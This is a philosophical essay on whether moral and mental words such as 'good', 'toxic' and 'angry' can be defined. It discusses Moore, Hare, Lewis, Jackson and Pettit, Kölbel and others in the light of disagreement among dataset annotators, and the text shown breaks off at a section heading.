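Annotators' values probably matter more when they give their own moral verdicts than when they label mental states, since people can agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts. Values affect a judgement that a writer is angry only indirectly, for instance through sympathy for her cause. The difference should be smaller when annotators identify the moral content of a text rather than give their own verdict.

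The studies described here do not settle whether this expectation is right. Mohammadi, Davani, Hettiachchi and their colleagues related annotators' characteristics to labels for sexism, offence and hate speech, but not to emotion labels. For emotion labels, annotators with similar backgrounds disagreed widely about Hemingway's novel, and demographic similarity to the author helped readers of social-media posts only slightly, but neither study measured values. Background and values also have mostly modest effects on normative labels, so the evidence doesn't show a clear difference between the two kinds of label.

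In a direct test, the same annotators would judge how morally wrong each comment is and what emotion it expresses, complete a questionnaire about values relevant to the comments, and relabel some of the comments later. Relabelling is necessary because slips limit how much of the variation values can explain. Suppose values account for 10% of the variation in each label, while slips account for 20% in the moral label and 60% in the emotion label. Once slips are excluded, values explain 12.5% of the remaining variation in the moral label and 25% in the emotion label, a twofold difference that is absent from the raw figures.

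## Attempts to define moral and mental words

Two annotators may still disagree about a comment after correcting their slips and learning its context, possibly because they mean different things by "hateful" or "angry". An analytic definition, which captures what competent speakers mean by a word, would help show whether they do. Philosophers have tried to define both moral and mental words this way, and some have concluded that it cannot be done.

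### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that nobody can define "good". He considered the definition that good things are those we desire to desire. This is more plausible than defining them as those we desire, since a smoker may crave cigarettes and wish she didn't. But people can ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. If the definition were correct, they would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and Moore thought it obvious that nobody has anything so complicated in mind.

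The philosopher Bruno Verbeek sets out the general argument in premises, which run roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some other expression, such as "pleasant".
2. Then "this is pleasant" means the same as "this is good".
3. So anyone who asks whether a pleasant thing is good shows that she doesn't understand the word "good".
4. But people who understand the word can sensibly ask this, and they can ask the same about any other proposed definition.
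5. So no other expression means the same as "good", which must stand for something simple and indefinable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that the argument applies equally to "right", "ought" and "duty". It also applies to some annotation guidelines. Perspective defines a toxic comment partly as one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. If one commenter politely corrects another's arithmetic, and the other leaves in embarrassment, a reader can accept all this and still ask whether the correction was toxic.

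A common reply is that a correct analysis need not be obvious. A child who can tell circles from ovals could still sincerely ask whether a flat curve whose points are all equally far from a centre must be a circle, although the answer follows from what a circle is. The third step therefore fails for "circle", and it may fail for "good". Moore's defenders can answer that the child's doubt disappears once someone explains the definition, whereas doubts about definitions of "good" have lasted for more than a century. This is some evidence for Moore, but those doubts may have lasted because ethics is harder than geometry.

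The argument is also about the meanings of words. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists found out that it was. Likewise, even if no other expression means the same as "good", being good and being pleasant could be the same property.

### Hare on commending and condemning

R. M. Hare agreed in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that no description captures the meaning of "good", but thought this was because people use the word to commend things. He imagined a missionary among cannibals who apply their word for "good" to bold people who collect many scalps, while the missionary applies "good" to meek and gentle people. If the words only described people, the two sides would have no dispute, since they can agree on who is bold and who is meek. They disagree because they are commending different kinds of people.

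Hare held that moral judgements also prescribe conduct. On his account, an annotator who calls it wrong to post the insult to the divorced man is telling people, including herself, not to do such things in similar circumstances. Another annotator may agree with her on every fact about the post and still reject that instruction.

However, people also use moral words without prescribing anything. Someone who says "If it was wrong to post this, the moderator will delete it" isn't condemning anyone, yet "wrong" seems to have its usual meaning. Peter Geach made this objection, and philosophers who share Hare's general approach are still trying to answer it. Hare's view also has difficulty with people who act against their own moral judgements. He had to say that someone who calls eating meat wrong but keeps eating it either can't help it or isn't using "wrong" in its full sense. Many people would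 say that she means what she says and is weak-willed.

### Foot and Williams on words that also describe

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that the facts settle the evaluation for some words, such as "rude". If a guest offends his host by showing a lack of respect, nobody can accept that description and deny that he was rude. A follower of Hare could reply that someone who sees nothing wrong with disrespect might avoid the word, but avoiding it doesn't show that the guest wasn't rude.

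Bernard Williams popularised the term "thick" for concepts such as courage, brutality and treachery in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He argued that the facts guide how people apply these concepts, and that applying one usually gives somebody a reason to act.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thick word can be split into a description and a separate evaluation. For example, the commenter called the divorced man a "coward". If a coward is defined as someone who avoids danger out of fear, with the speaker's disapproval added, the description also fits a woman who leaves her house before a flood. To exclude her, the definition has to require that the fear was excessive or that the person ought to have faced the danger, and both conditions are evaluative. Williams doubted that anyone could predict how people will apply such a word to new cases without grasping the point of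 the evaluation. Calling someone a coward also ascribes fear to them, so a definition needs both mental and moral vocabulary.

### Gallie on concepts that people go on contesting

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that endless dispute is part of the proper use of some evaluative words. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. Each team has its own style, relying on speed, direction or swerve, and its supporters call it the champions because they think it plays best. The supporters disagree about what counts as playing well, and no general principle could settle their disagreement.

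Gallie listed seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. Under the first five, people must use the concept to credit someone with a valued achievement, and the achievement must be complex. People must be able to rank its parts in different orders of importance, and the achievement must be open to changes that nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word and have some understanding of their criteria.

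A word that people confusedly apply to different things could meet these five conditions, so Gallie added two more. All sides must trace their use of the word to an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as a team that first showed how to play the game. It must also be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Democracy was one of Gallie's real examples. Some people think it is primarily the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others give priority to equal access to office or to continuous participation by citizens. All of them can claim to continue a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie was less sure that democracy met his last condition, because competition over the word might inflame political conflict instead of improving democracy.

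"Toxic" names a fault, so it doesn't fit these conditions as they stand. "Healthy conversation", the phrase Price and colleagues put to their crowd workers, fits better because it names an achievement with several parts. A worker who values frankness will rank those parts differently from one who values courtesy. But it is hard to think of an exemplar that all the workers would recognise, and without one they may simply have different things in mind.

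Gallie also questioned the common view that "good" has a basic moral use on which all rational people would agree if they knew the same facts. When one person calls a man a good husband, another may agree that he was faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his voice, but still hesitate to call him one. Duty raises a related problem. Philosophers usually hold that a duty binds anyone in a similar situation, but some duties depend on which view of social justice a person accepts. If "similar" includes holding the same view, the requirement is trivial, and if it doesn't, the requirement often can't be applied. Gallie left readers to draw their own conclusions about both words.

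### Ryle, Wittgenstein and outward behaviour

Mental words seem simpler to define, because anger and pain affect what people do. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that many mental words describe dispositions. Calling a glass brittle means that it would break if someone struck it, not that something hidden is going on inside it. Likewise, calling someone angry means that she is likely to snap at people, slam doors and so on.

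Behaviour depends on several mental states at once, so no single state corresponds to a fixed list of actions. An employee who is furious with her manager but wants to keep her job might smile and thank him. Ryle could say that angry people snap at others unless they want to avoid the consequences, but then the definition of "angry" contains another mental word, "want". Defining "want" by behaviour leads to the same difficulty, because the employee will smile only if she believes that smiling will help. Roderick Chisholm and Geach both made this objection in 1957.

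Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "an 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria". When a child hurts herself and cries, adults teach her to say "ow" and later "it hurts" instead. If pain had no connection with how people express it, nobody could teach the word or correct someone who misused it. Wittgenstein did not mean, however, that pain is the same as crying.

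On the usual interpretation, Wittgenstein's criteria are good evidence for a mental state but don't guarantee it. Someone who groans after a fall is normally in pain, but an actor who groans on stage normally isn't. The criteria therefore explain how people share the word "pain" without giving a definition that settles every case. In a labelling task, the text is usually the only outward criterion, and the same words can come from different states of mind, as with the comment about the on-time train.

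### Lewis's network

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, avoided Ryle's problem by defining all the mental words together. He compared them to names in a detective's story. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X fired through the windows. Listeners have never heard these names before but understand them from the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

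Lewis replaced the detective's story with the platitudes about the mind that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A toy theory with three platitudes about pain illustrates the method.

- Injury tends to cause pain.
- Pain tends to cause distress.
- Distress tends to cause groaning.

Joining the three and replacing each mental word with a variable gives a statement T(x, y):

injury tends to cause x, x tends to cause y, and y tends to cause groaning

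T(x, y) contains no mental words. The claim that some pair of states fits it is

∃x ∃y T(x, y)

where ∃ means "there is". Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. Pain is then the x, and distress the y, in the only pair that makes T(x, y) true. The toy theory relates pain to distress and distress to pain, but the definition isn't circular, because both words disappear at the same time.

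Suppose brain researchers found that injury tends to cause a neural state N1, N1 tends to cause N2, and N2 tends to cause groaning. If no other pair of states fitted this pattern, it would follow that pain is N1 and distress is N2. Lewis stressed that scientists would deduce this from the meanings of the words and the scientific findings, rather than assume it for simplicity.

Three platitudes are too few, however. Injury also causes a signal in the spinal cord, which causes pain, which causes groaning by way of distress. The signal and pain therefore fit T(x, y) as well as pain and distress do. Lewis thought that if two sets of people fitted the detective's story equally well, X, Y and Z would name nobody. By the same rule, "pain" in the toy theory would name nothing. Adding platitudes can fix this, such as that people in pain usually believe they are in pain and want it to stop. People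 don't have such beliefs and desires about the signal.

A fuller theory can also handle the furious employee by including the platitude that angry people tend to snap at others unless they want to hide their anger and believe they can. "Want" and "believe" then become variables too. Lewis allowed for mistakes by requiring only that most of the platitudes be true, much as listeners would still identify the murderers if the detective had got one of the times wrong.

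Lewis proposed that mental words mean what they would mean if people had invented them as parts of a theory. He called the story of that invention a myth and said he had not tested his hypothesis about meaning, but he offered one piece of evidence for it. Many philosophers have found some form of behaviourism plausible, as one would expect if the platitudes about pain and behaviour were part of what "pain" means.

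The philosopher John Foster objects that such definitions leave out what experience is like. He argues that someone blind from birth could learn every physical and functional fact about sighted people without fully knowing what seeing is like. A defender of Lewis can reply that blind people use the word "see" correctly, so what they lack may be an experience and not part of the word's meaning. The objection is stronger for sensations than for intentions or beliefs, which may not feel like anything. It also raises an open question like Moore's, but about a mental word instead of a moral one, because one can grant that a man is in the state that injury causes and that makes people groan, and still ask whether it hurts.

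### The same method for moral words

Jackson and Pettit (2023) apply Lewis's method to moral words in *Moral Functionalism*. They start with folk morality, ordinary people's beliefs about right and wrong, and divide it into three kinds of clause.

| Kind of clause | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Non-moral descriptions with moral ones | Killing is typically wrong |
| Internal role | Moral words with one another | What is best is always permissible |
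| Output | Moral beliefs with action | People who believe they ought to give up meat tend to do so |

They then replace the moral words with variables, as Lewis does with mental words. If T is the whole of folk morality and xᵢ stands where "right" stood, the definition is

an act is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (the act has xᵢ, and T(x₁, …, xₙ))

On this theory, right acts have whatever property fills the place of rightness in folk morality. According to *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit* (1995), Jackson and Pettit meant an earlier version of the theory to help defeat non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes Hare's. They wanted to show that moral judgements can be beliefs and still have more than an accidental connection with motivation.

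The definition doesn't by itself show whether it was wrong to insult the divorced man. Someone would first have to work out which property fits the clauses best. If that property were causing more suffering than happiness, the answer would depend on how the insult affected him, his children and other readers. If it were treating someone with contempt, those effects would matter less.

As evidence, Jackson and Pettit describe how people argue about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would permit punishing the innocent (an input clause), that people need not always do what is best (an internal role clause), and that nobody could live by such a demanding theory (an output clause). Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer all these objections, they would have won, because there would be nothing left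 to argue about. Jackson and Pettit's theory would also explain why Moore's question feels open, because the definition is so long, and so much of it is in dispute, that nobody could recognise it as obviously correct.

Folk morality contains prejudices and contradictions, so Jackson and Pettit base the definition on "mature" folk morality, the theory that people would reach after removing them. This makes the meaning of "wrong" hard to know today, since it depends partly on how future arguments turn out. Jackson and Pettit hope that people would converge on one theory but accept that this may not happen. In that case, people would mean slightly different things by "wrong", and some of their apparent disagreements would only be about what the word means. Jackson and Pettit add that every account of moral language has to allow for this possibility.

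### The permutation problem

Michael Smith objected in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a network of platitudes may not single out one property for each word. This is called the permutation problem. In his example, people know that orange lies between red and yellow, and that red things normally look red. If everything they know about colours has this form, then once the colour words are removed, red and yellow could trade places and every platitude would still be true.

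A small moral network has the same weakness. Suppose it contains only the platitudes that people praise fair acts, that people praise kind acts, and that fairness and kindness sometimes conflict. Replacing the two moral terms with x and y leaves only the claims that people praise acts with x or y and that x and y sometimes conflict. Fairness could be x and kindness y, or the other way round.

Adding that acts with y usually relieve someone's suffering would identify y as kindness. But honesty and loyalty could still take the place of fairness, since people praise both and both can conflict with kindness. The natural way to exclude them is to say that fair people give others what they deserve, but "deserve" is also a moral word, so a variable has to replace it too.

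Input clauses offer a partial answer. If the network includes many cases described without moral words, such as a teacher giving the same mark for identical work, honesty and loyalty will no longer fit. This depends on whether people accept enough clauses of this kind that contain no hidden moral vocabulary. Lewis's method is easier to apply to pain, because people can describe injuries and groans without mentioning the mind. It could still fail there, as the nerve signal shows.

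*How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* (Suikkanen, 2024) explains that Smith instead analysed moral judgements as being about what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do. A man tempted to post an insult would ask what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational. This analysis avoids the permutation problem because it doesn't try to remove all normative words and keeps "rational". But if two fully rational people could want different things, it would give no single answer about the insult. Suikkanen argues that the proposal remains problematic.

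### Classifying emotions without a definition

People may not need a definition to use a word well. Beverley Fehr's 1982 thesis, *Prototype categorization of emotion*, tested whether the everyday concept of emotion depends on prototypes, or clearest examples. On this view, people compare a new case with clear cases such as anger, and the category has no sharp boundary.

Fehr carried out six studies of emotion terms. Asked to list emotions, people named happiness, anger and sadness earlier and more often than respect, awe and boredom. They also agreed when they rated how good an example of an emotion each of 20 terms was. They were quicker to confirm that a typical example was an emotion, and more likely to answer "emotion" when asked what general category it belonged to. When people listed the attributes of each term, the typical emotions shared more attributes with the rest of the category.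 However, people agreed little when they had to name types of a particular emotion, because English has few single words for these types and people had to invent descriptions.

Fehr concluded that people can use the concept of emotion in an orderly way without being able to define it. She and James Russell developed this argument in a 1984 article with seven studies, which proposed that whether something is an emotion is a matter of degree.

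Fehr's studies show that people can classify emotions consistently without a definition in mind, but a definition may still exist. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though "odd number" has an exact definition. People may use a prototype to recognise cases quickly and other knowledge to reason about them. Fehr's studies are also mainly about the general word "emotion", and someone who is unsure whether boredom is an emotion can still easily recognise that she is bored.

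Russell (2003) adds that some languages have no word for emotion, and that everyday ideas about the mind are not necessarily correct. He cites the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who found no basis in the brain for grouping the various processes as emotion. If LeDoux is right, Lewis's method might find something that fills the role of fear but nothing that fills the role of emotion.

### Causes and reasons for action

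Many philosophers connect mental words with what causes a state and what it makes people do, but moral words with what people ought to do. Jackson and Pettit accept part of this contrast. They say that pain draws attention to damage and tends to make people limit it, but they deny that there is a comparable feeling of obligation. In their view, people form moral beliefs in response to how they understand an act, for example as keeping a promise or causing needless pain.

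In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith restates the problem this link with action creates, which is that three plausible claims are hard to hold together. First, judgements about what is right seem to express beliefs about an objective fact. Second, someone who judges an act right is normally motivated to do it. Third, motivation seems to require a desire as well as a belief, and the two are distinct. "He is in pain" raises no such problem, because believing it without feeling any urge to help casts no doubt on whether someone understands the word "pain".

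The asymmetry is weaker for moral functionalists, whose output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. It is also weaker if moral assessment is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally, as some philosophers concluded from Knobe's story about the chairman. But suppose philosophers found the property that best fits folk morality, and the insult to the divorced man had it. The commenter could accept this and still ask whether she ought to have kept quiet. Jackson and Pettit would answer that the discovery settles her question if they have defined "ought" correctly. Hare would say that she still has to decide what to prescribe, whatever philosophers discover about the property.

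## Whether disagreement shows that a concept cannot be defined

Moore and Hare reached their views about "good" by considering what people can sensibly ask and dispute. Someone might hope to reach a similar conclusion from annotators' labels alone.

1. If a concept has a definition, competent users who know the relevant facts will apply it alike.
2. Annotators are competent users who know the relevant facts.
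3. Annotators do not apply moral labels alike.
4. So moral concepts have no definition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. "Definition" here must mean an analytic definition, since a platform can write an operational definition for any label.

If disagreement among annotators showed that moral concepts cannot be defined, it would also show that "curious", "nervous" and "afraid" cannot be defined, since annotators apply those words differently too. Supporters of the argument probably don't want that conclusion. To reach a conclusion about morality in particular, they would have to treat agreement as a measure of how definable a concept is, and argue that moral concepts are less definable than mental ones because annotators agree on them less.

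### Definitions that leave people disagreeing

Annotators can disagree about a concept that has an exact definition. A prime number, for example, is a whole number greater than 1 that is evenly divisible only by 1 and itself. If annotators had ten seconds to say whether 8,051 is prime, most would have to guess, because its smallest prime factor is 83 (8,051 = 83 × 97). On a long list of such numbers, their kappa would be close to zero, even with the definition on the screen.

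A defender of the argument can fairly reply that these annotators lack a relevant fact, the number's factors. But this reply makes "knows the relevant facts" a very demanding condition. Annotators would have to know everything that bears on whether the label applies, which takes more than reading the comment carefully.

Vague definitions are a harder case for the view that disagreement shows a concept cannot be defined. A puppy is a young dog, but two vets who have all the relevant information about an eleven-month-old dog may still disagree about whether it is a puppy. The definition is correct, but it is vague because "young" is vague.

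Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, use the linguist Chris Barker's definition of "tall", which is roughly having a height above a standard that the context supplies. If this is right, every competent speaker follows the same definition, but two speakers can still disagree about whether a man of 183 cm is tall because they have different standards in mind.

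Replacing the flexible standard for "tall" with a sharp cutoff, such as 185 cm, would not remove all disagreement. Two people measuring the same person might get results a centimetre apart. This would rarely matter in a random sample of adults, but they would often disagree about men between 184 and 186 cm. Their kappa would depend on whom they measured, just as annotators' kappa depends on which texts dataset builders choose.

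These cases show that a concept can have a definition without producing agreement. People can also agree on how to apply a concept they can't define, such as "red". Nearly everyone with normal colour vision calls ripe tomatoes red and limes green, but hardly anyone could say in other words what makes something red. Physicists can describe the light that red things reflect, but people used the word competently long before anyone knew about wavelengths. This is a problem for the comparative version, because high agreement on "red" is no sign that "red" is easy to define. It doesn't contradict the first premise, which is only about concepts that have definitions.

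### Whether annotators are competent and informed

Many annotators judge comments without seeing the surrounding conversation, so they don't know the relevant facts. Poorly paid crowd workers also have little reason to spend time on a puzzling text. When such people disagree about a comment, they may be imagining different circumstances.

Annotators may also lack competence with the concept they are labelling. English speakers have years of practice with "wrong", but "benevolent sexism" is a term from psychology, and the German project's "moralising" was broader than the everyday concept. People who label texts with these terms are partly learning a new concept, so their disagreements are weak evidence of how competent users apply it.

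However, haste and ignorance do not explain all the disagreement. The two researchers who labelled parliamentary speeches for sexism had plenty of time and context, but their agreement was still low. The students who labelled messages to chatbots agreed with their own earlier answers more than with each other. A defender of the argument could rely on cases like these instead of the crowdsourced data.

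The defender must then say what makes someone competent. If competence means applying the word correctly, two people who disagree about a clear, fully described case can't both be competent. The first premise would then be safe, but nobody could count the researchers as competent before knowing which of their labels were right. A useful test of competence has to allow two people to pass it and still disagree. For example, people could count as competent if they know that "sexist" is a criticism, accept the same textbook cases and can explain their labels in terms that others recognise. The researchers were surely competent by that test, but it doesn't guarantee that competent users will agree about harder cases.

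### Why the comparison with mental concepts fails

The comparative version of the argument requires agreement to be lower on moral labels, and the figures do not show this. Workers who judged the same posts for *Social Bias Frames* agreed slightly less on intent than on offensiveness. If agreement measured definability, "offensive" would be slightly more definable than "intended to offend". In the cyberbullying data, agreement was higher on harmful intent than on aggressive language, so by the same reasoning harmful intent would be more definable.

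Differences among emotions are a more serious difficulty. Kappa on Reddit comments was 0.65 higher for gratitude than for grief. When annotators judged the same texts for intent and for either offensiveness, sexism, hostility or aggression, the coefficient for intent never differed from the other by more than 0.19. Rarity and other features of the datasets affect all these figures, but if agreement showed how definable a concept is, gratitude would be far more definable than grief, which is hard to believe. Grief is roughly distress at a loss, and gratitude is roughly a warm response to someone's kindness. Neither definition is perfect, but the one for grief is no worse, and annotators agree about gratitude because people express it by saying "thanks".

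The highest agreement on any normative label came from annotators who used a rubric to rate how virtuous or wrong acts were, based on short descriptions. Those ratings are close to thin judgements, which makes it harder to defend the claim by limiting it to thin terms such as "wrong". Moral philosophers have concentrated on these terms, and the limit would at least avoid lumping "wrong" together with "hostile".

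### Disagreement as a sign of shared meaning

Some philosophers treat moral disagreement as evidence that people share a concept. Hare imagined a missionary and a group of cannibals who disagree about which people are good, and he took their dispute as a reason to think that they mean the same thing by "good". If the missionary's word meant, among other things, "doing no murder", and the cannibals' word meant something like "collecting the most scalps", both sides could be right about whom they call good. They would no more disagree than two people would if one used "bank" for a riverside and the other used it for a business. Yet the missionary and the cannibals do seem to disagree.

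Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, criticise theories on which moral words work like scientific words for natural kinds, of which "water" is the usual example. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to that liquid and ours to H₂O. If a visitor from Earth said "This isn't water" and a local said "It is", they would have nothing left to argue about once they understood the chemistry.

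Horgan and Timmons's best-known thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, applies this to moral words. As *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, a naturalist needs some account of what "right" refers to. One possibility is whatever property of actions causally regulates how people praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximising happiness, and that on an otherwise similar planet it is something else, such as obeying a strict set of duties. On this account, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.

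*Moral Kombat* gives an example in which Sonya says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano, who comes from another world, says that they are not. If they use "wrong" to refer to different properties, Sonya is asserting one thing and Kano is denying another, so they don't contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons find this incredible. Learning the chemistry ends the dispute about water, but learning what regulates each planet's use of "wrong" would not end Sonya and Kano's dispute. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "wrong" has the same meaning on both planets and that the naturalist's account of it must be mistaken.

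One annotator might apply "toxic" to comments that contain insults, while another applies it to comments likely to make somebody leave the discussion. If each annotator's own pattern of use fixed what she meant by the word, their different labels for a polite but crushing reply would not conflict. Anyone who thinks the labels do conflict has a reason to think the annotators share a concept, which a definition could try to capture.

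Even if annotators who disagree share a meaning, that doesn't prove the concept can be defined. The shared meaning might be simple, as Moore thought, or lie in the act of commending, as Hare thought. But both views rest on what remains in dispute after people agree about all the descriptive facts. A low kappa among annotators who may not agree about those facts is much weaker evidence that a concept cannot be defined.

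Intuitions about the two planets are also open to question. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) offers three replies on behalf of the naturalist. The first is that the story leaves out too much and becomes less convincing when someone fills in the details. The second is that readers who take its stipulations seriously have reason to revise their first impression. The third is a compromise in which moral judgements describe natural properties, but the last "ought" before someone acts expresses an attitude. Sonya and Kano could then mean different things by "wrong" and still be in conflict about what to do.

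*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the practical point that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know what is right both in her own sense and in the local sense, and still have to ask which to consult when deciding what to do.

### Disputes about what a word should mean

Plunkett and Sundell hold that people can really disagree without meaning the same thing by a word. In their view, people disagree when they accept things that conflict, such as incompatible beliefs or plans, whether or not their sentences contradict each other. In one of their examples, one person says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus and another replies that there are two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree, because one believes that there is exactly one proton and the other that there are exactly two.

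The previous example involves no difference in meaning, but Plunkett and Sundell think many disputes do. Oscar and Callie are cooking chilli together. Oscar tastes it and says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and no fact about their kitchen settles how hot food must be to count as spicy. Each uses the word with a different threshold and, by doing so, recommends that threshold to the other. The choice matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they have agreed to call a dish spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

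People can also negotiate the meaning of words that seem to have a fixed meaning. In an example from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, callers to a sports radio programme argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he was and which races he had won. One side consistently used "athlete" for animals as well as people, and the other used it only for people. Plunkett and Sundell conclude that the two sides probably had different concepts and were arguing about which one the word should express.

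Suppose two people in a policy debate disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses the United Nations definition, which includes inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other uses the US Justice Department's former definition, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a major body function. Both may be applying their definitions correctly, so their disagreement doesn't show that torture cannot be defined. It does leave a choice between two definitions, and that choice has consequences for prisoners.

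"Toxic" works in much the same way on a platform that hides toxic comments. An annotator who wants rude comments to stay visible has a reason to use the word narrowly, even if she agrees with her colleagues about how rude a comment is. This counts as disagreement even if she never talks to them. Plunkett and Sundell argue that people on the two planets disagree about which concept should guide their lives before they meet.

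It is less clear how many annotators hold such a view. A worker who clicks through hundreds of comments may just be reporting her first impression, without recommending how anyone else should use "toxic". Negotiation better describes what happens when annotators meet to discuss their labels, as they did early in Trager and colleagues' project, or when researchers argue over the wording of a guideline.

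Plunkett and Sundell treat negotiation as a serious candidate for explaining each moral dispute, but they do not claim that it explains them all. They recognise that their analysis is hardest to apply to the most basic words, such as "ought" and "good". If two people disagree about which concept "ought" should express, they are arguing about how they ought to use the word, and it is hard to say what "ought" means in that argument if they don't share a concept for it.

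Disagreement that survives full information may not be unique to moral words. Plunkett and Sundell treat "athlete" as a partly evaluative word, since calling someone an athlete can be a form of praise. But Landrum, in *Non-Epistemic Disagreements*, observes that the question of whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete has no apparent normative content, although people could know everything relevant to it and still disagree.

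### Disagreement without a mistake

The argument from disagreement also assumes that competent and informed people who apply a word differently have no common standard. But for some words, a shared standard may allow different answers. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have given the matter enough thought.

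A short proof seems to rule this out. Let p be the claim that Matisse is better.

1. Olivia believes p, and Felicity believes not-p.
2. If p, then Felicity believes something that is not true.
3. If not-p, then Olivia believes something that is not true.
4. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

Kölbel reviews the ways in which philosophers respond.

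| Position | Do Olivia and Felicity disagree? | Has either made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated realism | Yes | Yes, even if nobody can find out who |
| Mitigated realism | Yes | One belief is false, but neither woman reasoned badly |
| Intuitionist realism | Yes | It is false that neither has, but this does not entitle anyone to say that one of them has |
| Indexical relativism | No, each is describing her own preference or standard | No |
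| Simple expressivism, such as A. J. Ayer's | No, each is expressing a preference | No |
| Kölbel's relativism | Yes | No, each belief is true from the believer's own perspective |

Kölbel changes the fourth step so that two people can still disagree without either being mistaken. In his version, it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. He thinks people can have different perspectives on some subjects, such as taste, but not on others, such as the number of chairs in a room.

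He rejects indexical relativism because people distinguish between what they prefer and what is better. Suppose that on Monday he prefers Matisse and believes that Matisse is better. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he has changed his mind. He can say that he did prefer Matisse on Monday, but that his belief that Matisse was better was false. An annotator could say something similar about a joke that did not offend her until she learned its history.

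Kölbel's account separates competence in using a word from agreement about what it applies to. In his view, people learn rules for using "delicious" when they learn the word, but the rules do not require everyone to find the same food delicious. A child who calls chocolate ice cream delicious when her teacher dislikes it has made no error. If she calls it delicious but has no inclination to eat it under normal conditions, she has probably not understood the word. A word could therefore have exact rules, and perhaps a definition, even if competent and informed people apply it to different things.

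Philosophers dispute whether people can disagree about what is wrong without either side being mistaken. Kölbel lists moral value among the candidates for such "faultless" disagreement, but he takes most of his examples from taste, where he thinks the intuition is strongest. Many people think nobody is mistaken in disliking sardines, but would not say the same about approving of tormenting animals. According to *Faultless Moral Disagreement*, moral realists can accept faultless disagreement in a weaker sense, where the absence of fault concerns how people formed their beliefs. Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, discusses a related view that Crispin Wright once held, on which two people may have all the relevant information, use the same standards and reason without fault, although only one of them is right. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a flawless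 method would then have led someone to a false belief.

In *Disagreements*, Cohnitz and Marques describe how some philosophers have argued that if disagreements about a subject are faultless, there are no objective truths about it. Even if that inference is sound, its conclusion is about moral truth, not about whether anyone can define moral words.

Some differences between labels are not disagreements in Kölbel's sense. Two workers can give different answers about whether a tweet offended them without contradicting each other, but their answers still count as a disagreement in the calculation of kappa. The same is true when annotators report the emotions they feel while reading.

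### When a guideline replaces the concept

Another reply to the argument is that annotators do agree when they are given a written definition, as they did with Röttger and colleagues' long guidelines for hate speech. This would be a good reply if the guidelines captured what people ordinarily mean by "hate speech", but the annotators could have reached the same agreement by learning a new concept with the old name.

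Cases that ordinary speakers find clear would show whether a guideline has sharpened a concept or replaced it. Suppose that untrained people with plenty of time and context are unanimous on 700 of 1,000 posts and divided on the other 300. If a guideline gives the ordinary answer on 690 of the 700 and also settles the 300, it has mostly sharpened the existing concept. If it reverses 200 of the unanimous answers, it has replaced the concept with another one, even if the people using it agree with each other. Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose posts that had divided earlier annotators, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

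Researchers could also explain the guideline's reasons to untrained people and ask whether they accept its rulings. Someone who answers "I hadn't thought of that, but yes, it is hateful" treats the ruling as a discovery about her own concept, while someone who answers "It may break your rule, but it isn't hateful" does not. This survey would be a version of Moore's open question and would have the same weakness. People can fail to recognise a correct definition, so a few refusals would not prove much.

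Even a guideline that passed both tests might not contain an analytic definition. It could be a list of a hundred rulings on slurs, quotations and jokes, each of which ordinary speakers accept, with no account of what the hateful cases have in common. Such a list would help annotators agree, but it would not answer philosophers' question about the concept.

Replacing a concept is sometimes the right choice. A platform has to tell its users in advance what it will delete, and ordinary usage may be too unsettled for that. But suppose its staff must decide whether insults to a profession count as hate speech. Plunkett and Sundell would call this a question about how people should use the word. If annotators agree because they follow the staff's rule, their agreement is not evidence that the staff chose the rule well.

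### What evidence would support the inference

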